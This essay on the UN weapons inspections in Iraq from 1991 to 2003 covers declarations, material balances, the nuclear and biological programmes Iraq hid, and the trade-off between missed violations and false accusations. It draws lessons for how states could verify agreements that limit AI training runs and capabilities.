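# Iraq's weapons inspections and the 2003 intelligence failure: lessons for verifying AI capabilities that can be hidden

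## What inspectors in Iraq had to verify, and the two ways to be wrong

After the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the United Nations sent weapons inspectors to Iraq. They had to find the country's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, make sure they were destroyed, and then monitor Iraq so that it could not rebuild them. Over the next twelve years, the outside world badly underestimated Iraq's weapons at some points and badly overestimated them at others.

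At first, real programmes went unnoticed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, affirmed that Iraq was not diverting its declared nuclear material. People widely took this as an all-clear, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, but Iraq was running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq also denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995, by which time UN inspectors had inferred one from purchase records. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq on the ground that it still had banned weapons. Investigators who searched the country afterwards confirmed that it had none left, as The Conversation recounted in 2021.

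The two errors are linked. Inspectors learned in the early 1990s that Iraq had lied to them and that they had sometimes believed the lies. By 2002, a true denial from Iraq sounded just like the earlier false ones.

### Resolution 687 and the three inspecting bodies

The UN Security Council set the rules in *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991 as the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless", under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, all stocks of the poisons and germs that fill them, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The same applied to the plants that made them. The resolution also barred Iraq from acquiring or developing nuclear weapons and required it to hand over any material usable in them. Iraq had to promise never to acquire any of this again.

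The ban covered more than a list of weapons, which made it harder to verify. Missiles were banned only if their range exceeded 150 kilometres. The Council had also included research and development, so a laboratory could fall under the ban even if it contained no weapons.

Compliance was worth a great deal of money to Iraq. The Council had imposed a trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under paragraph 22 of the new resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council approved a war compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had completed all its disarmament obligations. Limits on selling civilian goods to Iraq followed a looser rule. The Council would review them every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could cover grievances other than weapons. The arms embargo would stay until the Council decided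 otherwise. Paragraph 22 offered nothing for partial compliance, and because relief under it needed the Council's agreement, any of the five permanent members could block that relief.

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, describes UNSCOM as a subsidiary organ of the Council. Its first head was Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme through a special Action Team, but only UNSCOM could choose undeclared sites for inspection, including nuclear ones. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, often for a couple of weeks at a time. This gave it people with first-hand knowledge of weapons programmes, but also exposed it to the allegations of spying that helped end it.

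In December 1999 the Council's Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA until 1997. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's duties and its unresolved disarmament questions. Its inspectors were UN employees, funded by a share of Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts* (2002). The resolution also offered an intermediate reward, which paragraph 22 had lacked. The Arms Control Association notes that the Council declared its intention to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated.

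### Declare, inspect, monitor

The process began with Iraq's own declaration, due within fifteen days, of the locations, amounts and types of all its banned items. Inspectors would check the declaration, and Iraq would then hand over the listed items, and anything else they found, for destruction. The Council allowed 45 days to plan this work and another 45 to carry it out, so it evidently expected the work to take months. But Iraq kept rewriting its declarations, which the UN called "full, final and complete disclosures". By September 1997 it had submitted a fifth one for the biological programme alone.

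The inspectors had extraordinary powers, which Jonathan Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, lists in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996). They could visit any site, declared or undeclared, without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also copy and keep documents, interview staff, take samples, fly over the country and install remote-controlled cameras. Tucker points out that Iraq, as a defeated state, had to accept terms that no country would agree to in a negotiated treaty. Proposals to use Iraq as a model should take this into account.

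UNSCOM also sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with intelligence about sites Iraq had left out. Even a false declaration was useful, because inspectors could check it for contradictions and compare it with what foreign suppliers had sold.

In the last stage, long-term monitoring, inspectors were to watch the factories and laboratories Iraq was allowed to keep and track its imports, so that it could not secretly restart its weapons programs. Iraq refused to accept the monitoring plans until November 1993. UNSCOM then had to compile baseline data, a record of what each site contained and did, so that inspectors could detect changes on later visits. It rejected Iraq's earlier reports as inadequate for this and received new declarations in January 1994, according to UNSCOM (1994).

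The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established* (1999), which presents an expert panel's review of the inspections, describes a flaw in this sequence. UNSCOM had designed its monitoring assuming that Iraq would already have disclosed everything and given up every banned item, so the system was never meant to search for hidden weapons. When Iraq's disclosures turned out to be incomplete, UNSCOM had to run a separate search alongside the monitoring. The IAEA planned more pessimistically, assuming that Iraq still knew how to use any nuclear material it might obtain.

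### Correctness, completeness and the material balance

A declaration can be incorrect, meaning it states something false, or incomplete, meaning it omits something it should contain. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed 53 long-range missiles. In March 1992 Iraq admitted to 89 more. Inspectors could have found all 53 declared missiles where Iraq said they were, but that would not have revealed the other 89.

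The IAEA (2013) told its governing board that its standard agreements with states give it the right and the obligation to verify both properties. In practice, before 1991, it concentrated on nuclear material at the sites that states declared. In 1993, after finding undeclared nuclear work in several countries, it began a reform programme to improve its checks on completeness, according to its glossary of safeguards terms.

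For weapons that a state has bought or built in known numbers, inspectors have a tool that bears on both properties. A material balance compares what the state acquired with what it can show that it used, destroyed or still holds:

unaccounted for = acquired − (used + destroyed + still held)

Iraq had imported 819 missiles of banned range. By 1999 UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of them, which left two.

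That good result was possible because the number of imports was firm. But UNSCOM warned in its closing account of the disarmament work, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), that its balances often rested on Iraqi figures it had not been able to verify. In 1998 it had found a document suggesting that Iraq used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Lowering the number used by 6,000 raises the number unaccounted for by the same amount, although nobody has seen those bombs. UNSCOM drew up no balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side.

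"Unaccounted for" therefore describes a gap in the records. The item may still be in a bunker, it may have been destroyed years ago without a record, or it may never have existed except as a clerk's error. In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. According to the UN's transcript, he added, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but he did not rule out that they did.

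Counting helps less with dual-use items, which have both permitted and prohibited uses. A fermenter can grow vaccine cultures or anthrax, so an inspector who finds one still has to judge what it is for. Tucker writes that the evidence at dual-use plants usually lay in small technical details that only people who knew the production process could spot. Destroying the declared weapons plants did not remove Iraq's ability to make biological agents. The 1999 panel noted that Iraq could make them quickly with simple equipment, most of it dual-use.

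### Missed violations and false accusations

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake: a missed violation, which statisticians call a false negative, and a false accusation against a party that is complying, which they call a false positive.

With the same evidence, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 dual-use plants, ten of which hide weapons work. If they treat any unexplained piece of equipment as a violation, they might catch nine of the ten but wrongly accuse 50 of the other 990. If they insist on documents or physical traces of a weapon, they might wrongly accuse only five plants but catch just four of the guilty ones. Under the first rule, 50 of the 59 accused plants are innocent, because innocent plants are so much more common. Better evidence, such as a test that separates the two kinds of plant more reliably, can reduce both errors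 at once. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's technical advisers considered the risk of detection alongside the probability of a false alarm when they tried to quantify the aims of nuclear inspections.

In Iraq, this trade-off became an argument about the burden of proof. Up to 1995, UNSCOM had reported some favourable conclusions to the Council, mostly based on taking Iraq's declarations at face value. It had to revise them when Iraq handed over a cache of documents that August. From then on, it demanded physical remains or records to support each claim. In August 1998, Iraq tried to reverse the burden by insisting that UNSCOM either show that Iraq was keeping banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most important information and that reversing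 the burden would make serious error likely.

UNSCOM was right to worry about missing violations, because Iraq had already shown how much it could hide from inspectors who trusted it. But under the rule that UNSCOM defended, a state that had destroyed its weapons and kept no proof could not pass. Strictly applied, the rule means that such a state is "not verified" rather than "guilty". A false accusation occurs when somebody treats the two as the same.

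The UN Security Council's panel accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove the absence of things that are easy to conceal, and it called the acceptable amount "a policy judgement". Governments therefore had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and they could weigh the two errors very differently.

### Timeline, 1991 to 2003

The dates up to 1996 follow the UN's own chronology of the inspections.

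- **April 1991:** The Security Council adopts resolution 687; Iraq accepts it and submits its first declarations.
- **June to September 1991:** Inspectors find equipment and documents from a secret nuclear weapons programme.
- **March 1992:** Iraq admits to undeclared missiles and chemical weapons, and says it secretly destroyed most of them in 1991.
- **November 1993:** Iraq accepts long-term monitoring.
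- **July to August 1995:** Iraq admits to an offensive biological programme; five weeks later Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, leaves for Jordan.
- **May to June 1996:** UNSCOM supervises the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant.
- **16 December 1998:** UNSCOM and IAEA inspectors leave Iraq.
- **17 December 1999:** The Security Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.
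- **November 2002:** Inspections resume.
- **March 2003:** Inspections stop on the eve of the US-led invasion.

### The same problem with AI

States that agreed to restrict artificial intelligence would face the same two errors, and how badly would depend on what they chose to restrict. A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights file can copy, run and modify the model. Training takes compute, the computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually takes far less compute than the original training. Inference, which means running the trained model to get its outputs, also takes compute.

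One kind of agreement would limit large training runs, for instance by capping the compute used to train any single model. The verifier would have to establish where the big concentrations of chips are and what they have been used for. This looks much like the missile problem. Large runs need thousands of chips, buildings to house them and a heavy power supply. Since few companies make the most advanced chips, an inspectorate could also try to draw up a material balance, comparing the number of chips made with the number located. A declaration would be correct if the listed data centres were used as their owners said, and complete if there were no others.

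Verifying an agreement that restricted a capability or a use would require much more. If states banned models able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, or banned the use of AI to break into other countries' power grids, the verifier would have to establish that no copy of a banned model's weights survived anywhere in the country, that nobody had fine-tuned a permitted model into a forbidden one, and that inference on lawful chips was not being used for the banned purpose. Chips are dual-use, and the same permitted model might be used for lawful and unlawful work within the same hour. A material balance would not work for weights, because copying a file uses nothing up. Inspectors who watched a state delete a banned model could see the same thing whether the state had deleted every copy or kept one on another drive.

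## The nuclear programme that inspectors missed before 1991

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these facilities occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Hansard (1991) records that the inspectors found no significant diversion of nuclear material.

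Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere on the same site. A bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, usually to about 90 percent for a weapon. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that four experimental machines began enriching uranium in Tuwaitha's building 80 in the spring of 1988. Iraq was also building a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and a copy of it further north at Ash Sharqat. Davis and Kay, two scientists who served on the later inspection teams, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

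### Why the visits found nothing

The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, applied to declared nuclear material and not to whole sites, as Davis and Kay point out. An inspector who confirmed that all the reactor fuel was there had done the job, even if undeclared work was going on in the next building. The visits therefore tested whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but not whether they were complete. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the international community as a whole, because governments assumed that states which signed the treaty would keep to it and so never asked for a system that could detect a secret programme.

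The IAEA had the right to demand a "special inspection" beyond the declared material, but by 1992 it had never done so, and there was no record of any government asking it to do so in Iraq. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA was reluctant because demanding entry to a sovereign state's undeclared sites could set off a major crisis. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who became deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team in 1992. The IAEA also had little to base a demand on, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Kelley writes that the United States knew a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was secretly producing refined uranium ore, but the IAEA did not.

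A wider mandate would have helped the inspectors, but it would not have corrected a technical misjudgement they shared with the intelligence agencies. Iraq's main method of enrichment was the calutron, a machine the United States had developed for its first atomic bombs. It fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so the two kinds of uranium land in separate collectors. The United States had dropped the method soon after the Second World War because others were more efficient, and few experts expected anyone to revive it. Davis and Kay call this misjudgement a major intelligence error.

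Iraq saw advantages in the old method. Much of the design was in the open literature, and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq ordered the magnets' huge iron cores from European foundries in rough form, which attracted no suspicion, and finished them at home. At Tarmiya it buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used.

Even the narrow check on declared material had gaps. Iraq secretly made a few grams of plutonium, the other material used in bombs, at the Soviet-built reactor that the IAEA was inspecting. About half came from a dummy fuel bundle, meant only for display, that Iraq had filled with uranium. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but making it was a violation, and the inspectors missed it.

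The more serious danger was that Iraq could remove material between inspections. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered their scientists to build a bomb within six months from the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA had been counting. The IAEA visited only about once every six months. Albright reports that the work was several months behind schedule when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors learned of the plan only after Hussein Kamel left Iraq in 1995.

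### The convoy and the car park

The first inspection team under Resolution 687, led by Demetrius Perricos, arrived in May 1991. It soon located most of the declared nuclear material, including used reactor fuel that Iraqi staff had moved to pits on farmland during the bombing, but it found no direct evidence of a secret programme. Iraq had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, and Thorne writes that some seemed to have been wrecked further after the air raids, with debris from elsewhere spread over the traces. But Iraq had said that Tarmiya made electrical transformers, and the team noticed that the site's power supply was far too large for that work. One building alone drew on more than 130 one-megawatt transformers.

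Over the next few weeks, the team received outside help. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. An Iraqi who had fled abroad during the inspection said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Veterans of the American wartime calutron programme then studied the team's photographs from Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

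The second team, under David Kay, set out in June to find them. On 23 June it reached a military site at Abu Gharaib, where inspectors photographed crates through the fence but could not get in. Iraq let the inspectors in three days later, but by then the site was empty. The team had always given at least six hours' notice, but on 28 June it drove unannounced to a military transport compound at Fallujah. The guards refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment on board. Iraqi security men opened fire, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film.

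On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. It still denied working on a bomb and maintained that it had complied with the NPT.

In September, an American-led team raided two office buildings in Baghdad that US intelligence had identified. At the first, inspectors found a large store of documents, but Iraqi officials took most of them back and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later said it had used the time to remove the papers on weapon design, according to the IAEA reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. At the second building, the inspectors refused to give up what they had seized. Iraqi forces held them in the car park from 24 to 28 September, while television crews broadcast the standoff worldwide, and then let them leave with the documents. The papers found in the raids included a progress report on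 an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress its nuclear core. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research, and a week later that it had built a complex at Al Atheer partly for that work.

### What inspectors, intelligence and informants each supplied

The inspectors used intelligence mostly to decide where to go. Satellite images led them to the trucks, and US intelligence picked out the two office buildings. The engineer who fled explained what the equipment was for. The inspectors then obtained photographs of the convoy and Iraq's own progress reports, proof that Iraq could not explain away. Kelley thinks the IAEA's team would almost certainly not have found the enrichment plants on its own.

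Intelligence agencies could not have uncovered the programme alone either. During the war they thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory, and only an on-site visit ruled both out. Satellites also missed Iraq moving its used reactor fuel to a farm. An inspector called Demetrius, evidently Perricos, recalls finding the fuel through long conversations with Iraqi staff, in an interview released by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Iraq's declarations also helped, sometimes by accident, as when one revealed Al Furat, a centrifuge factory that Western intelligence had not known about.

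### Rashdiya, the site that stayed hidden

Iraq had a second route to enriched uranium, the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier part collects at the wall. The programme had its headquarters at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, under the cover name "Engineering Design Center". *The Rashdiya Site* (2003), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, notes that the coalition did not bomb the site because nobody outside Iraq had discovered its purpose before the war.

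Rashdiya was much harder to spot than Tarmiya. In 1990 its most advanced work consisted of two test stands for single centrifuges, which staff took apart and hid at the end of the year. Iraq left the site out of its April 1991 declaration. In July it admitted to having a centrifuge programme and declared the factory at Al Furat, but still denied that the development work had taken place at Rashdiya. This partial admission helped to protect the rest of the programme. Iraq released much more information about its centrifuges only after Kamel left the country in August 1995.

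Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the programme, later described how he deceived the inspectors. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's 'Nuclear Mastermind' Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit* recounts that he lied to them repeatedly and once hid behind a wall for hours during a surprise raid. He also buried centrifuge designs and several key components in a barrel in his garden, which stayed there until after the 2003 invasion. The IAEA had warned in 1998 that it was prudent to assume Iraq had kept documents and sample components. It was right, but Iraq had no active nuclear programme and, according to the same newspaper, never tried to revive the work after inspectors dismantled it.

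### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a new agreement that states could add to their existing ones. The agency's governing board approved the model text in May 1997, and its *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly* said the protocol would give inspections "added teeth". States that adopt it must declare more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. The aim is to check that states' declarations are complete as well as correct, which some proposed frameworks for AI agreements also try to do. Baute argues that with such powers before the war, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. This is plausible because they were already visiting Tuwaitha, but it is less clear that the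 powers would have helped at Rashdiya, since inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there.

Environmental sampling detects the microscopic particles that nuclear work leaves on surfaces. Inspectors wipe a wall or a machine, and a laboratory examines the particles for signs of enriched uranium or plutonium. Former inspectors disagree about how much this helped in Iraq. Baute lists it among the techniques that uncovered the programme, whereas Kelley thinks it added little apart from river sampling, which showed no sign of secret plutonium production. The IAEA also contaminated several samples itself, and the results led to false accusations against Iraq. The agency later introduced strict controls to prevent contamination.

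The protocol is voluntary, so a state planning to cheat can decline to sign it. Even under the protocol, the IAEA's routine checks still centre on nuclear material. Kelley gives the example of a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Libya in the early 2000s. The IAEA missed it because the factory handled no nuclear material.

### South Africa, Iraq and the "coherent technical picture"

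Kelley took part in the nuclear inspections of both Iraq and South Africa. South Africa had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them by 1991. It announced this in 1993 and invited the IAEA to check. It let inspectors visit every place they asked to see, although it refused to name its foreign suppliers. Inspectors spent about 30 person-days in the field investigating the weapons, and hundreds more checking the uranium. In Iraq, the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days between 1991 and 1995. South Africa's cooperation explains much of the difference, though the Iraqi programme was also larger and more varied. Kelley warns against treating either country as a template.

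Forden (2018) argues in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* that inspectors succeeded in both cases by building a "coherent technical picture" of the programme, rather than by accounting for every gram of material. In South Africa, the IAEA had to give up on a countrywide material balance because an unexpectedly large amount of uranium had stuck inside the enrichment equipment. It instead used the plant's daily operating logs and the surviving weapon parts, and concluded that the amount of enriched uranium was consistent with the weapons South Africa had described. A full balance took more than a decade.

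The method works because the parts of a weapons programme constrain one another. The size of a casting mould indicates how much uranium went into each bomb. If the assembly records account for more uranium than the known plants produced, there must be another plant. Long absences in the employment records may mean specialists were working elsewhere. A state could forge one of these records, but it would struggle to forge all of them consistently. Forden therefore wants inspectors to look for evidence that contradicts the picture of the programme.

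Inspectors need the evidence intact to do this. Kelley regrets that inspectors in Iraq, fearing their mission might end early, destroyed centrifuge rotors before studying how the designs had developed. When they later asked about such items, Iraqi officials sometimes replied that the inspectors had destroyed them and should know.

A coherent picture of a weapons programme can also be incomplete. In 1998 the IAEA reported no significant discrepancies between its picture of Iraq's programme and Iraq's latest declaration, but warned that duplicate facilities or unconnected activities might exist outside that picture. Forden concedes that luck also played a part. Inspectors might never have seen some of the most important weapon documents if Kamel's departure had not prompted Iraq to hand them over.

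### After the surprise

Soon after the discoveries of 1991, inspectors overestimated what Tarmiya could have produced. They calculated, from the equipment's design and what Iraqi scientists told them, that it could have made 12 to 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, about enough for one bomb. Albright, who had taken part in the inspections, later went through the monthly reports seized in Baghdad and found that Tarmiya had run at about 5 percent of its design output in its best month. In total, the calutron programme had made roughly 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost none of it highly enriched.

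Iraq's conduct gave people reason to keep assuming the worst. In a briefing circulated with Annan's (1997) *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General*, the head of the IAEA's Iraq team told the Security Council that Iraq tended to disclose only what it thought inspectors already knew. Iraq had kept banned items until at least August 1995, and he asked why it would have done so if not to restart the programme. The suspicion was reasonable, but it meant that leftovers from the old programme could now count as evidence of a new one.

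By October 2002, when inspectors had been gone for almost four years, Albright was arguing that Iraq could probably build a bomb considerably faster than many other developing states because its earlier programme had been so vast. He wrote that the inspectors' absence raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress. He was judging what Iraq might be hiding by what it had hidden before. Baute puts more weight on the lack of inspections, which left governments with no findings from the ground to set against pessimistic readings of vague intelligence. The two explanations are compatible, since there was little new evidence without inspectors, and after 1991 few analysts would have taken that as reassuring.

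Experience was also lost. According to Kelley, the American analysts assigned to Iraq in 2002 started almost from scratch. That was the year of the claims about aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger, and much of the information that governments gave the IAEA consisted of suspicions the agency had resolved a decade earlier.

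## How the biological programme came to light, 1991 to 1995

Iraq hid its biological weapons programme inside plants that had, or appeared to have, a civilian purpose. The most important was Al Hakam, in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, which Iraq started building in 1988 to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. Iraq told inspectors that the plant made animal feed from single-cell protein, which comes from yeast or other microbes grown in tanks, and later that it also made a pesticide from bacteria.

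The calutrons revealed Iraq's nuclear programme once experts recognised them, because Iraq had no believable civilian use for them. The tanks and dryers at Al Hakam did have civilian uses, and inspectors took almost four years after their first visit in 1991 to establish what the plant was for.

### The first visits to Al Hakam

In April 1991 Iraq denied having any biological weapons. On 2 August, as the first biological inspection began, it admitted to a small military research programme at Salman Pak, near Baghdad, and said the results could have served either defence or attack. *Statement of Amy E. Smithson, PhD* (2011), by an American researcher who interviewed many of the inspectors, calls Iraq's approach a "hide-in-the-open strategy". Iraq let the teams into its plants and produced more than 200 people for interview over the years, but it had first removed documents and some equipment,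 replaced some of the staff and given the interviewees cover stories.

The first team, led by the British scientist David Kelly, found that Iraq had recently removed key buildings at Salman Pak, according to *Annotation for Germ Gambits*, the endnotes to Smithson's book on the inspections (Stanford University Press). Iraqi escorts took the team to a rubbish dump and showed it a crushed steel chamber made for tests with airborne germs. The remains of an animal cage rack were inside. Kelly called the missing buildings "negative evidence", since an innocent laboratory would have had little reason to demolish them. The UN told the press that the team had found a capability to research and test biological agents, but no weapons. Kelly wrote in a stronger report of his own that Iraq probably had an offensive programme.

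A second team visited Al Hakam that autumn. The buildings stood far apart, although companies usually put them close together so that staff can move between them easily. The site also had anti-aircraft positions and dummy bunkers. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* also mentions guard towers and a high barbed-wire fence, which seemed strange for a factory making chicken feed. The Iraqis said that every plant built in the late 1980s had bunkers because the country had been at war with Iran. Samples from the site showed no trace of biological agents.

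The team also saw a store of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which bacteria multiply. It had no time to list the containers and did not mention them in its report. That store later became central to the case against Iraq. The team was uneasy enough about Al Hakam to recommend that the UN monitor the plant and forbid any work there with disease-causing germs.

### Why the search stalled

Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's head, later said that the biological issue was "on the back burner" throughout 1992. UNSCOM sent only two joint chemical and biological missions that year, and one biological team in March 1993. The nuclear and missile programmes seemed more urgent, and there were thousands of chemical munitions to destroy. Ron Manley, a chemical weapons inspector, doubted that anyone in the British or American leadership really believed in a biological programme then. One official who handled biology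 at UNSCOM's headquarters told a newspaper that inspectors would never know more than Iraq had declared.

Ekéus was also wrongly convinced that anyone making germ weapons would need elaborate equipment to protect the workers, so he told his teams to find the programme by looking for that equipment. Johan Santesson, a Swedish adviser, warned him that the Iraqis were not bothered if workers became contaminated. In that case, a plant without safety equipment might still be a weapons plant.

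The assumption probably did most harm in April 1994. A team led by Volker Beck of Germany started work in Baghdad on 8 April (United Nations, 1994) and visited about 30 sites to check Iraq's latest declarations. Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, describes the team's internal report in his book *Saddam's Secrets* (1999). Guthrie and Perry Robinson (2007) summarise his account in a draft chronology in *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*. According to Trevan, the report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to produce biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, and that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities apart from technical omissions. Trevan writes that these conclusions infuriated some of the team's members.

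The verdict on Al Hakam rests on Trevan's account, but the Stanford University Press notes support the rest of this description. They record that the team's final report advised against tagging and monitoring dual-use equipment unless it belonged to a high-containment laboratory. Beck reported from Baghdad that it made no sense to include brewery fermenters in the declarations. One member, Jeff Mohr, recalled that when he tried to find out why there was an armed guard in a hospital, a colleague told him to mind his own business.

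Nuclear experts had made a similar mistake when they assumed that nobody would revive the calutron. In both cases, experts expected Iraq to work as a modern Western programme would. Some of the biological inspectors knew this was wrong because the United States' own programme, at its height, had made anthrax in fermenters that leaked.

### The purchasing office

The search revived in 1994, partly because inspectors returned to Iraq's dual-use sites to prepare for long-term monitoring. UNSCOM also gained staff with the right background, notably Richard Spertzel, a biological weapons specialist who arrived from the US Department of Defense at the end of March.

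In June and July 1994, a team led by Mohr recorded the growth medium at Al Hakam that the 1991 team had left out of its report. It was in containers of 25, 50 and 100 kilograms, some labelled with the name of the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID). Iraq described TSMID as an import office in the Ministry of Trade. In interviews that November, inspectors learned that it reported to the military and bought supplies for the research centre that ran Salman Pak and Al Hakam.

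The interviewers also questioned Rihab Taha, the scientist in charge of the programme, who broke down. Her reaction persuaded Rod Barton, an Australian inspector who had been neutral until then, that Iraq was hiding something. Innocent people also break down under questioning, so this was weaker evidence than the discovery about TSMID, which gave inspectors a buyer whose orders they could trace.

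Foreign intelligence helped at this point. In late May or early June 1994, Israeli officials told two UNSCOM staff members that Iraq had imported a large quantity of growth medium. In January 1995 they gave further briefings and supplied some documents about a purchase of 39 tonnes. American intelligence had told UNSCOM the previous October that Iraq had tried to buy ventilation equipment for "Project 324", but did not know what or where the project was. Iraq later disclosed that 324 was its designation for Al Hakam.

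### The growth-media calculation

Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium to identify infections, while a plant that makes vaccines or weapons needs it in bulk. Iraq admitted that TSMID had imported very large quantities in 1988, but said the imports were for the Ministry of Health, to supply hospital laboratories.

UNSCOM tested this by comparing the purchase with what hospitals used. It published the result on 10 April 1995 in a report to the Security Council, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). TSMID had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. Dividing one by the other gives the number of years the shipment would have lasted:

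39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years. Hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms in five years, so about 97 percent of the shipment would still have been in storage when the guarantee ran out.

Iraq said that somebody had made a mistake. People do sometimes add zeros to an order, so the quantity alone did not disprove this. But such a mistake should have produced too much of what hospitals normally buy, in the packs they normally use. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, while hospitals normally receive it in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened. TSMID had also bought only a few types, and the ones hospitals use most were not among them. Those it bought were suitable for growing the organisms that Iraq's military researchers had admitted studying.

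The purchase was not a single mistake either. UNSCOM had information that Iraq had bought more in 1989 and 1990, and found additional supplies in large packages. The Ministry of Health also went on buying small quantities through its own import office. In one case it ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after TSMID had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same ones. The ministry would have had no reason to place that order if TSMID had been buying for it.

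UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left some 17 tonnes missing, enough for about 85 years of hospital use. Iraq claimed that it had sent the missing drums to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them all, along with the paperwork, in the unrest after the Gulf War. It also said that hospitals in regions without riots, such as Baghdad, had received none. For this to be true, Iraq would have had to send the drums in 1989 only to regions where riots would break out two years later. Iraq also made no attempt to replace what these hospitals had supposedly lost, although it still had tonnes of the same medium in good condition.

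Iraq at first produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the medium and sent some of it to regional health centres. It later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents, and said that it had lost or destroyed all the originals. The forgeries weakened Iraq's case further, because a government that had really sent the medium to health centres might have lost its records but would have had less reason to invent new ones.

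This material balance covered an ingredient rather than the weapons. Inspectors could calculate it because Iraq admitted importing the medium and they could count what was left. The totals changed a little as more purchases came to light. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, reports that 42 tonnes were imported before 1991 and 20 were missing.

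UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these and other materials, and used some of them, to produce biological agents for weapons. The missing medium was good evidence that Iraq had produced agents on a large scale, but it could not show how much Iraq had made, whether it had put any into bombs, or whether any still existed.

### Supplier records and odd buildings

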